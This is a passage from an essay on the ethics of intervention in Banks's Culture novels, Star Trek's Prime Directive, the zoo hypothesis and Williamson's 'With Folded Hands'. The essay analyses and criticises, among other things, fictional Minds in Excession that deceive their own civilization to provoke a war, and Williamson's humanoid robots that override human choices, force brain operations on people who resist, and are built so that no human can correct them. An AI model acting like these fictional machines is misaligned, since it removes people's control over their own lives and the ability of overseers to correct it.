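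Proof that an intervention was justified can also come very late. In *Consider Phlebas*, the Culture fights the Idirans, a religious empire, in a war with 851.4 billion casualties. Millions of citizens protest by going into hibernation until the Culture can "prove" statistically that the war was morally justified. Hundreds of years later, the Culture calculates that the war prevented more suffering than it caused, and wakes them. Nobody can count suffering that never happened, so the calculation depends on an estimate made by the winners of the war. Perosteck Balveda, a Culture agent who fought in the war and then went into hibernation, chooses to die several months after she wakes.

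The Chelgrians have no comparable way to judge the Culture. After Quilan's mission fails, the Culture sends a weapon that kills the priest behind the plot and his closest associates. The Culture's own punishment for the war is its guilt, which no Chelgrian can enforce. Banks told Roberts he hoped readers could see how horrified the Culture was, and the horror does seem sincere.

### Earth as a control case

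Contact can't tell how much good it does unless it knows what happens to societies it leaves alone. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M Banks Culture Novels* (2017), an article on Tor.com, mentions that the Culture sometimes studies a planet and leaves it untouched to see how it develops. In Banks's novella *The State of the Art* (1989), that planet is Earth.

A Contact ship, the *Arbitrary*, studies Earth in 1977 while members of its crew live unnoticed in Paris, Berlin and other cities. One of them, Diziet Sma, sees the poverty and the arms race and wants the Culture to step in. Another, Dervley Linter, comes to love the planet as it is. He gives up his Culture bodily enhancements and stays, and muggers kill him in New York. The Minds decide against Sma and put Earth in a control group.

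A control group would help Contact tell whether its interventions work. Suppose that 60 of 100 promising societies will become peaceful within a century whatever Contact does, as will 20 of 100 unpromising ones. If Contact intervenes only in the promising societies and has no effect on them, 60% of those societies will become peaceful, compared with 20% of the others, and Contact will seem to have achieved a great deal. To avoid this mistake, it would have to choose at random which of a set of similar societies to help, and leave the rest alone. It would also need many societies in each group, because Earth alone shows only one of the ways such a planet might turn out.

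Contact may not be justified in using Earth as an untreated control. Doctors generally think it fair to leave some patients in a trial untreated only while they don't know whether the treatment works. If Contact has proved that interference usually helps, it is withholding a benefit from more than four billion people. If it hasn't, it lacks the proof that Banks says it must have. Contact might answer that it knows interference helps on average but must still learn which kind of help suits which kind of society. That would justify comparing two kinds of help, as doctors do when a good treatment already exists, but it wouldn't justify giving Earth none.

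Nobody on Earth agreed to take part, either. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Alabama, and it kept withholding treatment after penicillin became the standard cure. Although the researchers lied to the men while Contact tells the people of Earth nothing, in both cases someone with a remedy watched people suffer in order to learn from it, and the people couldn't ask for the remedy because they didn't know about the study.

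In 1977 humans had enough nuclear weapons to destroy their civilization. Either Contact would prevent a nuclear war, in which case it can't use Earth to learn how often such societies destroy themselves, or it is prepared to let a people die for the sake of its records. A Starfleet captain would also have left Earth alone, with the same result for the people living there. But he would have said that he had no right to interfere, while Contact thinks that it has the right and chooses not to use it.

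The experiment does seem to end eventually. Banks presents the appendices to *Consider Phlebas* as part of an information pack that the Culture prepares for Earth in 2110. So Contact delays its help by well over a century. This is kinder than refusing it for ever, but nearly everyone alive when the *Arbitrary* visited will have died by then.

### Gurgeh and Zakalwe

Wrong Questions argues that Chel is too easy a case, since almost anyone can agree that the Culture was wrong to interfere when billions died, and that Banks should have asked whether it is right to interfere when everything goes to plan. Banks comes closer to asking this in *The Player of Games* (1988), where Special Circumstances succeeds.

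Jernau Gurgeh, the games player of that novel, has everything he could want and finds nothing worth playing for. Mawhrin-Skel, an intelligent robot that Special Circumstances has supposedly rejected, tempts him into cheating during a game, records him, and threatens to expose him unless he helps it get its old job back. When Contact then offers him a journey to the distant Empire of Azad, he feels he has to go. The Azadians use a vast board game to fill every important office, including emperor. Gurgeh beats one player after another and finally the emperor, Nicosar. Nicosar dies in the violence that follows, and the empire collapses.

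Flere-Imsaho, a robot that has travelled with Gurgeh throughout, admits to him that Special Circumstances used him. At the end, the reader learns that Flere-Imsaho was Mawhrin-Skel all along and that Special Circumstances had arranged the blackmail.

This is manipulation in the full sense, because Gurgeh acts on false beliefs that his own side gave him. Even if he might have played worse knowing he was meant to destroy an empire, Special Circumstances could have asked him to accept a mission whose purpose it would explain later. Patients in medical trials give similar consent when they agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Quilan accepts both his mission to Masaq' and the temporary loss of his memory of it, which protects the plan from anyone who might read his mind. So the Chelgrian conspirators get better consent from their agent than the Culture gets from Gurgeh,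 even though they choose a grieving man who wants to die.

The empire's subjects don't consent either. In Azad one of the three sexes dominates and exploits the other two, and players sometimes wager their own limbs. The ruling class watches secret broadcasts of torture. Asking Nicosar's permission to end this would be absurd, and his victims couldn't have answered freely. Contact might presume that they would agree, as a rescuer does after an earthquake, but earthquake victims and their rescuers agree on what counts as help. Azad's subjects might have wanted a different emperor, independence for their planets or fairer rules for the game, and Special Circumstances chose for all of them. Banks spends little time on what they went through after the collapse.

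The plan does show some respect for the Azadians in one way. They believe the game reveals who is fit to rule, so when Gurgeh wins by playing as someone from the Culture would, he gives them a reason on their own terms to doubt their empire. An invasion would have shown only that the Culture had better weapons. But the authorities tell the public that Gurgeh has already been knocked out, so only the court sees him win, and it doesn't know why the Culture sent him.

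Zakalwe, in *Use of Weapons* (1990), knows much more about his employer than Gurgeh does. He fights for Special Circumstances on one planet after another and sets his own terms, which include help finding a woman from his past who he hopes will forgive him. But he seldom knows what a war is for. The Culture wants his side to lose one of these wars, and he does too well. He agreed to work for people who keep secrets from him, but the soldiers who died following him in that war had made no such agreement.

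Sma, Zakalwe's handler in this novel, defends her organization by saying that the normal rules of right and wrong break down in its work, as normal laws do in a black hole. Binder quotes her reply to the suggestion that this is just a good excuse for bad behaviour. She says that at least the Culture needs an excuse, and that many people need none.

Sma has a point, since people who feel obliged to justify themselves may sometimes stop when they can't. Her comparison is still a poor defence. The name Special Circumstances suggests that each operation is an exception that sets no precedent, but an organization with permanent staff, experienced agents and centuries of records has a regular practice. It could write down its rules and let other people examine them. If Sma can't state the rules, the statistics can't justify them either, because nobody would know what kind of act was being counted.

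### The doctor and the bodyguard

Banks compares more modest ways of helping in *Inversions* (1998), which is set on a planet with kings, torturers and crossbows. He hints but never states that the two main characters, Vosill and DeWar, come from the Culture. Vosill is King Quience's personal physician. In another country, DeWar guards UrLeyn, a general who has overthrown his own king. DeWar tells UrLeyn's young son stories about a land of plenty where two friends, who seem to be DeWar and Vosill, disagree over whether to help poorer peoples or leave them alone.

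Vosill treats the poor and tries to improve the kingdom by telling King Quience what she thinks of his laws and suggesting reforms, some of which he adopts. He can examine her reasons and often rejects them, and he could dismiss her at any time. Contact gave the Chelgrians no such choice. Her errors are also likely to be smaller, because if a reform fails, the king can reverse it without first discovering that a foreign power was behind it.

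But she lies about where she comes from, and several of her enemies die in unexplained ways. When the king's torturers are about to attack her, something kills them so quickly that her assistant, who is tied up nearby, can't tell how it happened. At the end, aboard a ship, she declines a dinner invitation because of "special circumstances" and then vanishes. The king can refuse her advice, but he doesn't know that she has a weapon nobody on his planet could defend against. Even if the king consents, his subjects haven't, though that objection applies to every reform in a monarchy.

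DeWar restricts himself to keeping one man alive, the ruler UrLeyn. This is still interference, because UrLeyn is at war and his survival greatly affects the people on both sides. DeWar kills assassins who might otherwise have changed the country's history. Then Perrund, a member of UrLeyn's harem whom DeWar loves, murders UrLeyn in revenge for what he and his soldiers did to her and her family. DeWar, who had known nothing of these crimes while he protected UrLeyn, helps her to escape.

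Quience's kingdom does better than UrLeyn's, but this is weak evidence for interference, because Banks chose both endings and gave the two visitors very different rulers to work with. Comparing the visitors' methods is more useful. DeWar has no programme for the country, yet his position at court gives him a large effect on it. Vosill tells the king what changes she wants. Any visitor who lives at a court will influence it, and Vosill's method at least lets the ruler argue back.

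### Whether the Culture is copying itself

In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath disputes the fourth premise. He argues that Roman and Chinese culture spread largely because they supported strong institutions, which kept order and made people richer. Heath thinks that once technology has solved those problems for everyone, no culture has a practical advantage left, and the winner will be the one that is best at spreading. He compares this to a chain letter, which does nothing for the people who copy it but spreads because enough of them pass it on.

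Heath thinks the Culture wins such a contest because it offers long life, pleasure and freedom, which attract nearly everyone, and because Contact makes other societies more like it. Citizens who can choose anything have trouble finding a reason to choose one life over another, and spreading freedom gives them a reason, so they won't stop. He concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself, though its citizens sincerely believe they are doing the right thing.

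Banks describes this need to feel useful more kindly. He told Roberts that the Culture, at its worst, resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread and sweets to the villagers. But he said that the lady's husband may have helped make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture did not help cause the suffering it tries to relieve. Roberts immediately pointed out that the Culture had helped cause the suffering on Chel.

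This need troubles other readers more than it troubled Banks. Binder mentions that Alan Jacobs, who wrote the *New Atlantis* essay, finds something dark in a society whose members depend on other people's suffering to give their own lives meaning. Wrong Questions compares interference to the dangerous sports that people play on Masaq', such as rafting on lava, because both add flavour and a hint of danger to safe lives. Needing to help doesn't necessarily make someone a bad helper, since many nurses and firefighters also find meaning in their work. Unlike nurses, though, Contact itself decides which societies need its help.

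Heath's theory explains some of Contact's conduct well. Contact tries to keep power from people it calls "carbon fascists", who think only human experience has value in itself. The Culture may be right about them, but the machines that run it aren't neutral. In *Use of Weapons*, Tsoldrin Beychae, a retired statesman Zakalwe has to bring back into politics, suggests that the Culture isn't as disinterested as it claims. It doesn't terraform planets, so it doesn't want others to. It believes machines can be conscious, and Beychae suspects it also thinks machines should run every civilization, which fewer people want.

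His suspicion matters most for the statistics. If Contact records a success whenever a society becomes more like the Culture, the success rate will measure how well the Culture spreads, and could be very high even if the society's people were no better off. A fairer measure would use things nearly everybody wants, such as enough food, a low risk of violent death and the freedom to leave. Better still, Contact could ask people afterwards, including those who lost by the change, what they thought of it.

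Sherryl Vint, a scholar of science fiction, has written about *Look to Windward* in terms of cultural imperialism, which usually means that a powerful society spreads its way of life at the expense of others, with or without governing them. The Culture doesn't take land or taxes from Chel, so it isn't an empire in the ordinary sense, but it did decide what kind of society the Chelgrians should have and hid this from them. Wrong Questions makes the charge harder to apply by noting how the high castes treat the low ones. Quilan sees one of his superiors torment and then murder a servant. That servant would have little reason to object to the Culture replacing his way of life, though he might still object that it hadn't asked him how to do it.

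Heath goes too far when he says that the Culture's only purpose is to copy itself. Such a society would hardly leave Earth alone, and Banks wrote that Contact tries not to turn other peoples into miniature Cultures. A reader commenting on Heath's essay also observes that every society, including the Idirans', spreads its ideas, so Heath's description doesn't single out the Culture. But Heath does show that the Culture benefits from spreading and that its citizens have trouble noticing this, which is enough to defeat the fourth premise, that Contact has no selfish interest. The Minds can't simply vouch for Contact either, since in *Excession* (1996) a group of them conspires to start a war. The argument then has to rely only on forecasts made by the people whose motives are in doubt.

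### Pacifists and their protectors

Scholars have used the Culture to discuss real interventions because it doesn't need oil, markets or territory. In 2001 Chris Brown, a theorist of international relations, published "Special Circumstances: Intervention by a Liberal Utopia" in the journal *Millennium*. Binder argues that the absence of material interests makes a conflict within liberalism easier to see. Liberals want to live in peace and let others choose how to live, but they also think everyone is entitled to freedom, including people under tyrants.

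Binder uses a distinction that the German sociologist Max Weber drew in a 1919 lecture. Some people act on principle whatever the consequences, while others accept responsibility for the consequences. Weber thought that a politician had to do the latter, because politics works by force, and evil means can lead to good results, or the reverse. His example was the Quakers of North America, whose pacifism kept them from fighting in the War of Independence even though they shared its ideals. Binder concludes that pacifists can survive only under the protection of a more warlike society, and that liberals may be unable to spread their values, or even keep them, without sometimes violating them.

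Special Circumstances commits the violations, and in Binder's account this makes it a moral buffer for other citizens, who can keep a clear conscience by distancing themselves from its agents when an operation fails. They look down on those agents but also envy their exciting lives. This is convenient for the citizens, but it weakens the argument from statistics. Guilt over failures gives the public a reason to look closely at the next forecast. If a separate organization absorbs that guilt, the public has less reason to look and can simply enjoy the good average and the feeling of having helped.

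Binder says that Banks, who reportedly tore up his passport to protest British involvement in the Iraq war, didn't oppose liberal interventions in principle. Some members of the Culture in his novels do oppose them. When the Culture voted to fight the Idirans, the humans and machines who refused left and formed their own society.

Their departure doesn't entirely support Binder's claim about pacifists. He also says that the Idirans were no direct threat to the Culture, so the people who left may not have needed its protection. But the Idirans believed that God required them to conquer and instruct other species, and those species did need someone's protection. Many of them would presumably have accepted the Culture's help if it had been offered. The Chelgrians never had a chance to ask for help or refuse it, so even a good case for fighting the Idirans doesn't show that the Culture was entitled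 to choose Chel's leaders in secret.

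## Exceptions, penalties and rival powers

The people a non-interference rule protects can't punish anyone for breaking it. The Mintakans had never heard of Starfleet, so they couldn't have complained to it. The Chelgrians learned what the Culture had done to them only because the Culture admitted it. A powerful party will therefore keep such a rule only if its own members or another power enforce it.

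### What happens to captains who break the directive

In "The Omega Glory" (1968), Kirk says that a captain's most solemn oath is to give his life, and even his whole crew, rather than violate the Prime Directive. According to Memory Alpha, officers have rarely, if ever, applied this oath literally. Kirk holds another captain, Ronald Tracey, to the directive. Tracey has lost his crew to a disease and is stranded on the planet Omega IV, where he thinks he has found the secret of living for centuries. He has used his phasers (beam weapons) to help one people, the Kohms, against another, the Yangs.

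Kirk arrests Tracey, but by then the Yangs have won the war. Their holy text is the United States Constitution, which they recite without understanding, and Kirk tells them that its words must apply to the Kohms too. When Spock asks whether this also violates the directive, Kirk says he only showed the Yangs the meaning of what they were fighting for. Tracey's offence was much worse, since he killed people for a secret he hoped to profit from. But stopping Tracey didn't require a lesson on the Constitution, and Kirk was the only person there with the authority to judge whether he himself had gone too far.

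The closest thing to an audit of a captain's record is in "The Drumhead" (1991). Norah Satie, a retired admiral, is looking for traitors aboard the Enterprise. When Picard objects to her methods, she puts him on the stand and charges that he has violated the Prime Directive nine times since taking command. He replies that his reports explain the circumstances of each case. Satie then discredits herself with an outburst, the hearing ends, and nobody returns to the nine violations. Starfleet already had the information, but an investigator used it only when she wanted to damage Picard. Picard had also written the reports himself, and the hearing included nobody from the planets concerned.

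Penalties don't last long, and some violators are never caught. In *Star Trek Into Darkness*, Kirk loses his ship after the volcano rescue, which Starfleet finds out about only because Spock files an honest report that contradicts Kirk's. Soon afterwards a terrorist kills Admiral Pike, and Starfleet gives Kirk the Enterprise back to hunt the killer. Mark Jameson, the admiral in "Too Short a Season", was never caught. He had freed hostages by giving their captor weapons, but he let Starfleet believe he had done it through skilful negotiation, and his career flourished.

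This leniency does not extend to everyone. A 2023 episode of *Strange New Worlds*, "Ad Astra per Aspera", puts Una Chin-Riley, Pike's first officer, on trial for hiding that she is genetically modified. Robert April, the captain who sponsored her entry to Starfleet Academy, testifies that he would have refused had he known, because regulations forbade it. *Blinded by Fear* (2023), a review of the episode, recounts how her lawyer then lists three occasions on which April broke the Prime Directive to save lives. April's breaches may all have been right, but he treats the Prime Directive as open to his own judgement and the ban on genetic modification as binding on Chin-Riley.

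Captains also seem readier to break the directive when keeping it would harm their own people. Peltz-Steele (2003) contrasts two *Next Generation* episodes in the law review article *On the Wagon Train to Afghanistan*. In "The Outcast", an alien society prosecutes one of its members in a way that arguably violates human rights, and Picard refuses to interfere. In "Justice", another society condemns the doctor's teenage son to death for stepping on a flower bed, and Picard takes him away. Letting the boy die would have been monstrous, but the alien in "The Outcast" could have said much the same about her own punishment.

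"Justice" is unusual because the weaker society has a protector powerful enough to stop Picard. The Edo, who passed the sentence, worship a being orbiting their planet. When Picard tries to leave with the boy, the being blocks the ship's transporter until he argues that there can be no justice while laws are absolute.

### Whether an unenforced rule is still a rule

Peltz-Steele argues that the directive can only be an aspiration, not a rule of law. Kirk and Picard both keep their commands after violating it, and he cites two other law professors, Scharf and Roberts, who observed that a captain with a compelling justification apparently suffers no penalty. He also cites the constitutional scholar Michael Stokes Paulsen, who complained that the writers honour the directive when it makes for a challenging plot and drop it when it would spoil a tidy ending. Paulsen thought the US Supreme Court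 treated freedom of speech in much the same way.

The Prime Directive can still be a rule even if captains break it. Courts often excuse someone who breaks a law to save a life, and the law stays in force for everyone else. The episodes are also a misleading sample, because they show the weeks when a captain faces a terrible choice and omit the many weeks when crews pass quiet planets and leave them alone.

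Peltz-Steele is more convincing when he says that no wording can prevent officers from reinterpreting a rule, but this makes it more important who interprets it. He applies his flexible directive to the American-led war in Afghanistan and concludes that some interference there was justified, partly by self-defence and partly by the approval of the United Nations Security Council, but he leaves open how much. The Council is at least an outside check, which a starship captain doesn't have, but it is a weak check on the United States, which can veto its decisions.

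In 2016 the technology news site Ars Technica asked lawyers who knew *Star Trek* well how the Prime Directive would work on present-day Earth. They concluded that it wouldn't work, according to Neatorama's *Why Star Trek's Prime Directive Could Never be Enforced* (2016). Existing space law gives some reason to agree. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds, but it creates no court to try violations and sets no penalties. It is stricter than the Prime Directive in one respect, because it makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space. Peltz-Steele thinks the directive would also have to restrain private parties to achieve anything, though he finds it hard to imagine how a free society could control them all.

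### Secret exceptions

When captains use discretion, people can at least compare their conduct with a public rule. In the *Voyager* episode "The Omega Directive" (1998), Starfleet has an exception that most of its officers don't know about. The Omega molecule holds enormous energy, and an explosion of only a few molecules can make warp travel impossible across a large region of space. Starfleet learned this from an accident in its own laboratory, which it covered up. Any captain who detects Omega must destroy it at all costs, and the Prime Directive is suspended until then. Peltz-Steele calls this a "peculiar, mandatory, and classified" exception.

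Janeway finds the molecules in the laboratory of a people whose resources are running out. Their leading scientist begs her to leave the molecules intact because he thinks his people's future depends on them, but she destroys them.

The exception is easy to defend. An accident would cut off societies that had no say in the experiment, and preventing harm to third parties is one of the better reasons to override somebody's choice. The secrecy has a purpose too, since publicity might encourage others to make Omega. But Starfleet could keep the chemistry secret and still announce that it will intervene against anything that threatens interstellar travel. Other governments could then argue about where the limit should be, or ask what the Federation owes to a people whose source of energy it destroys. Instead, the Federation has decided alone that preserving warp travel, on which its own power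 depends, matters more than another society's energy supply.

Janeway is following orders, but in *Excession* a group of Minds deceives its own civilization. The Excession is a black sphere, apparently older than the universe, and an informal circle of Minds takes charge of the Culture's response to it. Some of them also want to deal with the Affront, a fast-growing species that is systematically cruel to its subject peoples and to its own females and young males. They manipulate the Affront into stealing a store of old Culture warships to seize the sphere, intending to use the theft as an excuse for war.

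The conspirators have a serious moral case, since the Affront's victims can't free themselves and the Culture has long tolerated their suffering. But they could have argued for war openly and put it to a vote, as the Culture did before it fought the Idirans. Citizens who vote for war because the Affront has attacked can't give meaningful consent if Minds on their own side arranged the attack. The statistical defence of intervention also fails here, because the Culture would record the war as self-defence and never count it among its interventions.

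Admiral Alexander Marcus, who returns Kirk's ship in *Into Darkness*, has a similar plan. He sends Kirk to fire on the Klingon homeworld to start a war he thinks is coming anyway. Kirk's crew can understand what Marcus is doing and refuse to carry out his plan. The Culture's humans have little chance of working out what a Mind is doing, so exposing the conspiracy in *Excession* falls mostly to other Minds.

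The Minds punish one another with contempt. The ship *Grey Area* reads people's minds without permission, which the Culture regards as one of the worst things a Mind can do. It does this to find those guilty of genocide, but other ships shun it and call it by an obscene nickname. Losing the company of its equals may hurt a Mind more than a demotion hurts a captain. But when the crisis over the sphere begins, other Minds give the *Grey Area* a job because they find it useful.

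### When a rival does not hold back

In "A Private Little War" (1968), Kirk returns to Neural, a planet he remembers as peaceful from a visit as a young officer. The villagers now have firearms and are attacking his old friends, the hill people. He discovers the Klingons are supplying the guns, and decides to give the hill people weapons of the same kind and no better. He hopes a balance of power will keep either side from destroying the other. McCoy is appalled, and Kirk knows the war may never end.

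Up to this point, staying away from a planet has meant leaving it as it was. That was why the earlier calculation valued staying away at zero. Once the Klingons arrive, staying away leaves Neural to them. Let d be the harm a rival would do if nobody opposed it, and r the chance that it will really interfere. Intervening is now better than staying away when

p·b − (1 − p)·h > −r·d

or, rearranged, when p > (h − r·d)/(b + h).

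This example keeps the earlier benefit of 1 and harm of 5, now measured against a planet that neither power has touched, and assumes that an unopposed rival would do 3 units of harm. If the rival is certain to interfere, the required chance of success falls from 83% to 33%. A captain who is right 70% of the time should then intervene, because the expected result is −0.8 if she does and −3 if she stays away. If the rival has only a 20% chance of interfering, she needs to be right about 73% of the time and should stay out.

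A rival can therefore turn a bad intervention into the lesser evil. But an ambitious captain can also justify almost anything by exaggerating r. During the Cold War, both superpowers often defended their interventions by pointing to what the other would do. Kirk has proof that the Klingons are involved, and a captain should need that kind of evidence before she can use a rival to justify intervening.

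Even with proof, matching the rival's weapons may not work. The forty-year war Jameson caused began when he tried to balance his first delivery by giving the same weapons to the captor's enemies, which he described as his interpretation of the Prime Directive. He had less excuse than Kirk, because he had upset the balance himself, but both men assumed that fighters who can't win will stop. Fighters may go on because they hate each other or expect better weapons soon. On Neural, the Klingons are already planning to improve the villagers' guns, and Kirk will have to match the improvements.

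Kirk's decision may still be better than letting the villagers wipe out the hill people. But he treats the Klingon deliveries as a natural event, like the earthquakes on Drema IV, when the Federation could try to stop them through diplomacy or by intercepting the ships. If it succeeded, the hill people would need far fewer guns. The Klingons also have reason to bargain if the Federation could arm their opponents on another planet. The peoples of Neural cannot threaten either power themselves, so the rivalry between the two can sometimes protect them better than the principles of either.

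An earlier episode, "Errand of Mercy" (1967), has a simpler solution. The Federation and the Klingons are about to fight over the planet Organia, whose people look like harmless peasants. The Organians are in fact immensely powerful beings, and they stop the war by making every weapon on both sides too hot to hold. Kirk, who had come to protect them, angrily tells them that they have no right to interfere. The Organians can enforce peace because they are stronger than everyone else, so Kirk has to rely on their dislike of interfering to limit what they do. The planets he visits depend on his restraint in much the same way.

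### The zoo hypothesis

*Star Trek* has only a handful of great powers, but a real galaxy might have hundreds of independent civilizations. Some astronomers have considered whether a ban on interference could hold among so many, because such a ban might explain why humans have found no sign of anyone else. The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked where everybody was, since a civilization could cross the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed. In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, in which other civilizations exist but deliberately leave Earth alone, as the keepers of a nature reserve leave its animals alone.

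*Aliens on Earth* (2012) summarizes several versions that Ball considered. In the strictest, Earth is off limits. In others, a few alien scientists study it unnoticed or occasionally meddle. In another, the whole planet is a laboratory experiment. All require the aliens to control their own trespassers and prevent accidental disclosures.

They would have to do this almost perfectly. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) notes that a single dissenting civilization could end the isolation by making contact. If 100 civilizations each independently had a 99% chance of obeying the ban, the chance that all obeyed would be about 37%. With 500 civilizations, it would be less than 1%. Once one had made contact, the others could no longer keep humanity ignorant by staying silent. Clause (d) of the Prime Directive allows for the same situation.

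The hypothesis therefore works only if civilizations don't decide independently. In 2011 Thomas Hair proposed that the first civilization in the galaxy could have supplied a common culture. In his model, it might be alone for as long as 300 million years, which would give it time to influence each newcomer from the beginning. Each newcomer could then pass on the same customs.

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that this ignores distance. No influence travels faster than light. If two civilizations are 30,000 light years apart and the second learns to receive radio signals 10,000 years after the first, it will have 20,000 years to form its own ideas before it can hear anything. For each civilization and the next to arise, he therefore calculated

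H = c²t² − s²

where c is the speed of light, t the time between their arrivals and s the distance between them. If H is negative, the signal arrives too late.

In the simpler of his two models, Forgan scattered up to 10,000 civilizations at random around a ring of the galaxy. H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain of influence broke repeatedly. He then used a more realistic simulation of stars and planets. Even in a version with few civilizations, where the gaps between arrivals could reach about 300 million years, the chain broke at least once in each of 30 runs.

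Large groups with shared customs could still form even if the chain is broken. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, tried to count them. He again placed civilizations in a ring around the galactic centre and gave each an arrival time and a lifetime. The first to arrive leads a group. A later one joins if the leader's signal could reach it before it emerged and both would last long enough to communicate. The first civilization left out starts another group, and so on until every civilization belongs to one. A galactic club that could agree to leave Earth alone would need every civilization to be in the same group.

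Civilizations usually don't form a single club. With average lifetimes of 100,000 years and arrivals spread widely over time, nearly every civilization formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilizations. When more than 1,000 arrived close together, the number of groups fell to about three. A single club required both long lifetimes and closely spaced arrivals, and one very old civilization was not enough to unite the rest. The exact figures are unreliable, since the paper puts the necessary average lifetime at about 250,000 years in its results and at several million in its abstract.

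Forgan's model overstates the zoo hypothesis's chances by assuming that civilizations adopt the customs of any older civilization they hear from. The Klingons are in contact with the Federation but still arm the villagers on Neural. The model also understates the hypothesis's chances in another way, because groups that begin separately could later meet and negotiate a common policy. Forgan accepts this, but thinks such a policy would most likely be imposed, perhaps against the wishes of many who had to follow it. If he is right, a ban on interfering with young civilizations might exist only because a powerful group had interfered with older ones.

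Powerful civilizations might not need policing if only the restrained ones survive. Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, claims that superior technology combined with inferior morals guarantees self-destruction, perhaps within 100,000 to a million years. But he gives little support for this, and a society could be peaceful enough at home to survive while treating outsiders brutally, as many empires have. Even a civilization sure to destroy itself would have plenty of time to contact Earth first.

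The people in the zoo could also ask whether anyone is watching. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* argues for a way of sending messages designed for possible watchers. A reply would show that someone is there, but silence could mean either that nobody is listening or that the listeners' rules forbid them to reply. The message might also reach someone hostile who had never agreed to the rules.

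## Superhuman minds as permanent neighbours

When Durken asked Picard to leave Malcor III, Picard left, and the Malcorians went on running their own planet. People who live alongside a superhuman mind can't resolve the issue by asking it to leave. It affects them even when it does nothing, because they know it could intervene at any moment.

Suppose such a mind lives in a town whose people want a new bridge. It could forbid them to build one, which would be coercion. It could get the same result by showing them a misleading report on the riverbed, which would be manipulation. It could build every bridge they ask for until nobody in town remembers how, which would make them dependent. Or it could leave the town's engineers alone, but they would still know that it could design a better bridge in a second. It would then overshadow them without having wronged anyone. The mind could avoid coercion,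 manipulation and dependence by behaving better, but it would overshadow its neighbours however considerate it was.

### The Organians' ceasefire

Kirk himself complains about coercion in "Errand of Mercy" (1967), written by the producer Gene L. Coon. To keep the planet Organia out of Klingon hands, he offers its council military aid, schools and an end to disease. The council declines. According to Memory Alpha's *Errand of Mercy*, Spock finds that the society has not advanced for as far back as his instruments can measure, and calls it "an arrested culture". By the test Kirk had applied to Landru's planet six weeks earlier, this would have entitled him to overrule the council. He would have been badly mistaken, because the Organians outgrew physical bodies long ago and look like villagers only to give visitors something familiar to talk to.

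The Organians then disable both fleets. Kor, the Klingon commander, took his own capture calmly but is as outraged by this as Kirk is, according to Tor.com's review *Errand of Mercy* (2015). A listener's comment on Mission Log's *Errand of Mercy* quotes Kirk telling the Organians that they can't dictate how the Federation handles its relations with other powers. When Kirk starts to say what his side has a right to do, Ayelborne, the head of the council, asks whether he means the right to wage war and kill millions of innocent people.

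Ayelborne's answer is good. Most of the people this war would have killed had no part in starting it, and stopping one person from killing another isn't paternalistic. The Organians also demand little. They treat both sides alike, say openly what they are doing and leave each power to govern itself.

But an enforced ceasefire favours whoever holds the disputed territory when it begins. If the Klingons have conquered a planet by then, nobody may fight to free it, and nobody can overrule the Organians if they have made a mistake. The Organians don't always follow their own rules. In "Observer Effect" (2005), an episode of *Enterprise*, one breaks a rule against interference to save three lives. Humans are glad of that breach, but they would have no way to stop a harmful one.

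The ceasefire also has gaps. In "The Trouble with Tribbles" (1967), the two powers compete for a planet under an Organian treaty that awards it to whichever can develop it better, which is a clear improvement on fighting. By "A Private Little War", though, the Klingons are secretly arming villagers on Neural, and the Organians don't stop them. To prevent that kind of harm as well, the Organians would have to search cargo ships and listen to conversations throughout both powers' territory, so a protector that promises to prevent all harm can't also demand very little.

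### Protection without a limit

Jack Williamson had already imagined a protector that tries to prevent all harm in his novelette "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Small black robots called humanoids come to the town of Two Rivers with orders "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They call these orders their Prime Directive, and it requires them to interfere in everything. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry "Prime Directive" credits Williamson with introducing the term to science fiction, almost twenty years before *Star Trek* used it. In 1956, Poul Anderson used it for a secret order that forbids an interstellar police force to kill any intelligent being.

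The humanoids begin with a free trial. Underhill sells an older, clumsier kind of robot, and one of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more. A customer wants her money back for the robot she bought the week before. The bank sees how much the humanoids have deposited and calls in Underhill's loans. Each choice is reasonable, but together they put him out of business. When he tells a humanoid that he prefers to support his own family, it replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. The town comes to depend on the humanoids mostly through free choices, and by the time the humanoids start using force, there is little left that people could run without them.

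In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", the humanoids plan to put a humanoid driver in every car, because driving is too dangerous for people. Later they forbid anything else that might hurt someone, and they operate on the brains of those who resist.

Under this rule, a guardian will stop any activity that carries any risk, as long as stopping it does no harm of its own. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drive in the country gives Underhill 1 unit of enjoyment and carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would do him 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1, so the drive is worth 0.9 to him on balance. A guardian that counts only harm scores the drive at −0.1 and takes away his keys.

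Making the humanoids count happiness as well wouldn't help, because they already say they exist to increase it. They could give Underhill a chauffeur and, if he was still unhappy, an operation. Sledge, the old man who invented the humanoids and has been running from them for nearly fifty years, has that operation at the end and says he is happy. The rule gives no weight to a person's own decision apart from its effect on his safety and happiness. Rumata saw a similar problem in *Hard to Be a God* when he refused to hypnotize a whole people into loving work.

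William Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov's benevolent robots, which obey Three Laws. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* finds the same basic points in the laws and in Williamson's directive. If so, Asimov's laws share the fault. His First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and it outranks the Second Law, which requires obedience. A sufficiently capable robot that took the First Law literally would also have to take Underhill's keys, whatever he told it.

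After one of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet, Sledge designed the humanoids so that no human could misuse them. This also meant that no human could correct them, and the design ruined him. He and Underhill try to destroy the central brain that controls every humanoid, but they fail.

In a 1991 interview, Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother was terrified for him and kept him in a crib for too long. He felt overprotected by people he loved and so couldn't hate. A parent can justify a crib because the child will soon outgrow it, but the humanoids don't plan for Underhill to outgrow their care.

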